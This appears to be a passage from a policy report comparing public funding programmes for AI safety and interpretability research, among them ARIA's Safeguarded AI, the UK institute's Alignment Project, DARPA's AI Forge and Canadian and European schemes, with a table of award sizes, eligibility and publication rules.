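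ARIA cancelled an £18 million award because the technology had changed, which few public funders would do. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* describes the changes to its AI programmes as "bold revisions" that keep pace with the frontier. But ARIA had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the award. Another group, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled how those chains operate. ARIA let such projects finish but cancelled the larger phase that was meant to follow, though it considered extending the best of them.

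The programme also changed directors during this period but kept its aims. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it since before it began, replaced David Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. AI Forge may face the same change if Marge leaves DARPA in 2027, and a deputy who already knows the universities and the council would make the handover easier.

### How the two British bodies divide the field

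The institute mostly funds research on how AI models behave, while ARIA funds ways to prove things about the software and systems around them. An institute grantee might study why the refund assistant gives in to persistent customers. An ARIA team might prove that the payment software cannot pay more than $50 without approval, whatever the assistant does.

ARIA and the institute do not appear to have published a formal agreement on this division. It seems to follow from their different purposes. The institute needs to understand the models it tests, while an ARIA programme, Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, should pursue a capability that is unlikely to exist without ARIA's help. ARIA has some knowledge of what the institute is funding because it contributes to the Alignment Project.

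The division leaves a gap between early research and working tools. A team that finds a promising way to detect deception in a small model could get perhaps £450,000 from the institute. Turning the method into a tool that works on frontier models might take several million pounds and a common test against rival methods. The institute's grants are too small for that, and ARIA's large awards are for formal proofs. A start-up could seek venture capital from the fund's investors, but a university group that wants to give its method away has no obvious source of funding. An ARPA-style programme on interpretability would fill this gap.

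### Canada and other countries

Canada set up an AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. It shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American centre but has no connection with it. The institute runs part of its research through CIFAR, a charity that funds academics, and part through the National Research Council, a government laboratory. In 2025 CIFAR made a first set of one-year grants of about C$100,000 each, on subjects that included attacks on language models' safeguards and interpretable reasoning.

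Canada also joined the Alignment Project, and CIFAR advertised its first call. Joining a project like this lets a country with a small budget use another government's reviewers and selection process instead of building its own, although it gives up some control over the agenda.

Other governments have mostly treated interpretability and robustness as parts of "trustworthy AI" and do not run the work through a safety institute:

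- **European Union.** Horizon Europe, its main research programme, held a call in 2024 titled "Explainable and Robust AI". Its research projects normally need partners in at least three countries and last several years, so they suit joint research better than quick changes of direction.
- **France.** Confiance.ai, a programme of about €45 million that began in 2021, brought companies such as Airbus and Thales together with public laboratories. They developed methods for making AI in industrial products reliable enough to certify.
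- **Germany.** The Cyberagentur, which the defence and interior ministries oversee, funds high-risk cybersecurity research and is the closest of these to DARPA. Its HEGEMON project pays competing teams to find ways of evaluating generative AI models for security uses.
- **Japan.** The Japan Science and Technology Agency has funded team research on "trusted quality AI systems" since 2020.

These programmes show that interest in the subject extends beyond the safety institutes, but several were designed before large language models became common. They are better precedents for certifying a factory's inspection system than for controlling an AI agent that writes its own software.

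### The programmes compared

| | AI Forge | Alignment Project | Safeguarded AI (cybersecurity call) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | DARPA and NSF, with CAISI | UK AISI, with other governments, companies, philanthropists and investors | ARIA |
| Lead | Defence | Civil | Civil |
| Who may apply | US universities and military academies, one abstract each per cycle | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country, with no limit per organisation | Universities, companies and non-profits |
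| Award | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle, for 12 months | £50,000–£1 million, usually for 6–24 months | About £2.5–3.5 million per team, in eight-week cycles |
| Access to models | Cloud computing and model credits | Cloud computing and model credits | Less important, because teams verify software rather than study models |
| Publication | Open, as fundamental research, with a permissive licence expected | Case by case; grantees own their inventions and license them to the fund | The programme's tools are open source |

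DARPA restricts who may apply because it wants people who could later do classified work. The institute wants ideas from anywhere and has no nationality rule. A government that needs both could follow Britain in having no nationality rule for open research, and vet people only when a project moves to military use.

DARPA's limit of one abstract per university is also deliberate, but the British figures suggest that it is stricter than necessary. Britain set no limit, and the 466 institutions that applied sent fewer than two applications each on average. At that rate, AI Forge's 129 members would send about 220 abstracts, roughly a quarter of what the institute handled. Allowing two per university would remove many internal contests without overwhelming the reviewers.

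The difference in publication rules is more surprising, because the defence programme promises researchers more freedom than the civil one. The British fund's mix of backers is probably the reason, since an investor who has bought part of a start-up may want to keep its methods private. A planner could avoid the problem by adopting AI Forge's rule for all public grants and negotiating exceptions only with companies.

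Differences in budget and staff also explain much of who does the funding. The UK institute has about eight times CAISI's budget and has recruited more than 100 technical staff, so it could provide sponsors for 101 shortlisted teams. If each team took three days of a sponsor's time, that would be about 300 working days, well over a year's work for one person. CAISI could not easily spare that much time alongside its testing. But it could lend a few evaluators to advise AI Forge's shortlisted teams before Pitch Day, as long as those evaluators had no vote.

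The easiest thing to copy from ARIA is its central red team. Outsiders attack each verified system during the project, not only at a final demonstration, so its developers still have time and money to repair it. AI Forge could do the same for its robustness and control projects by paying one separate team to attack them all every two or three months.
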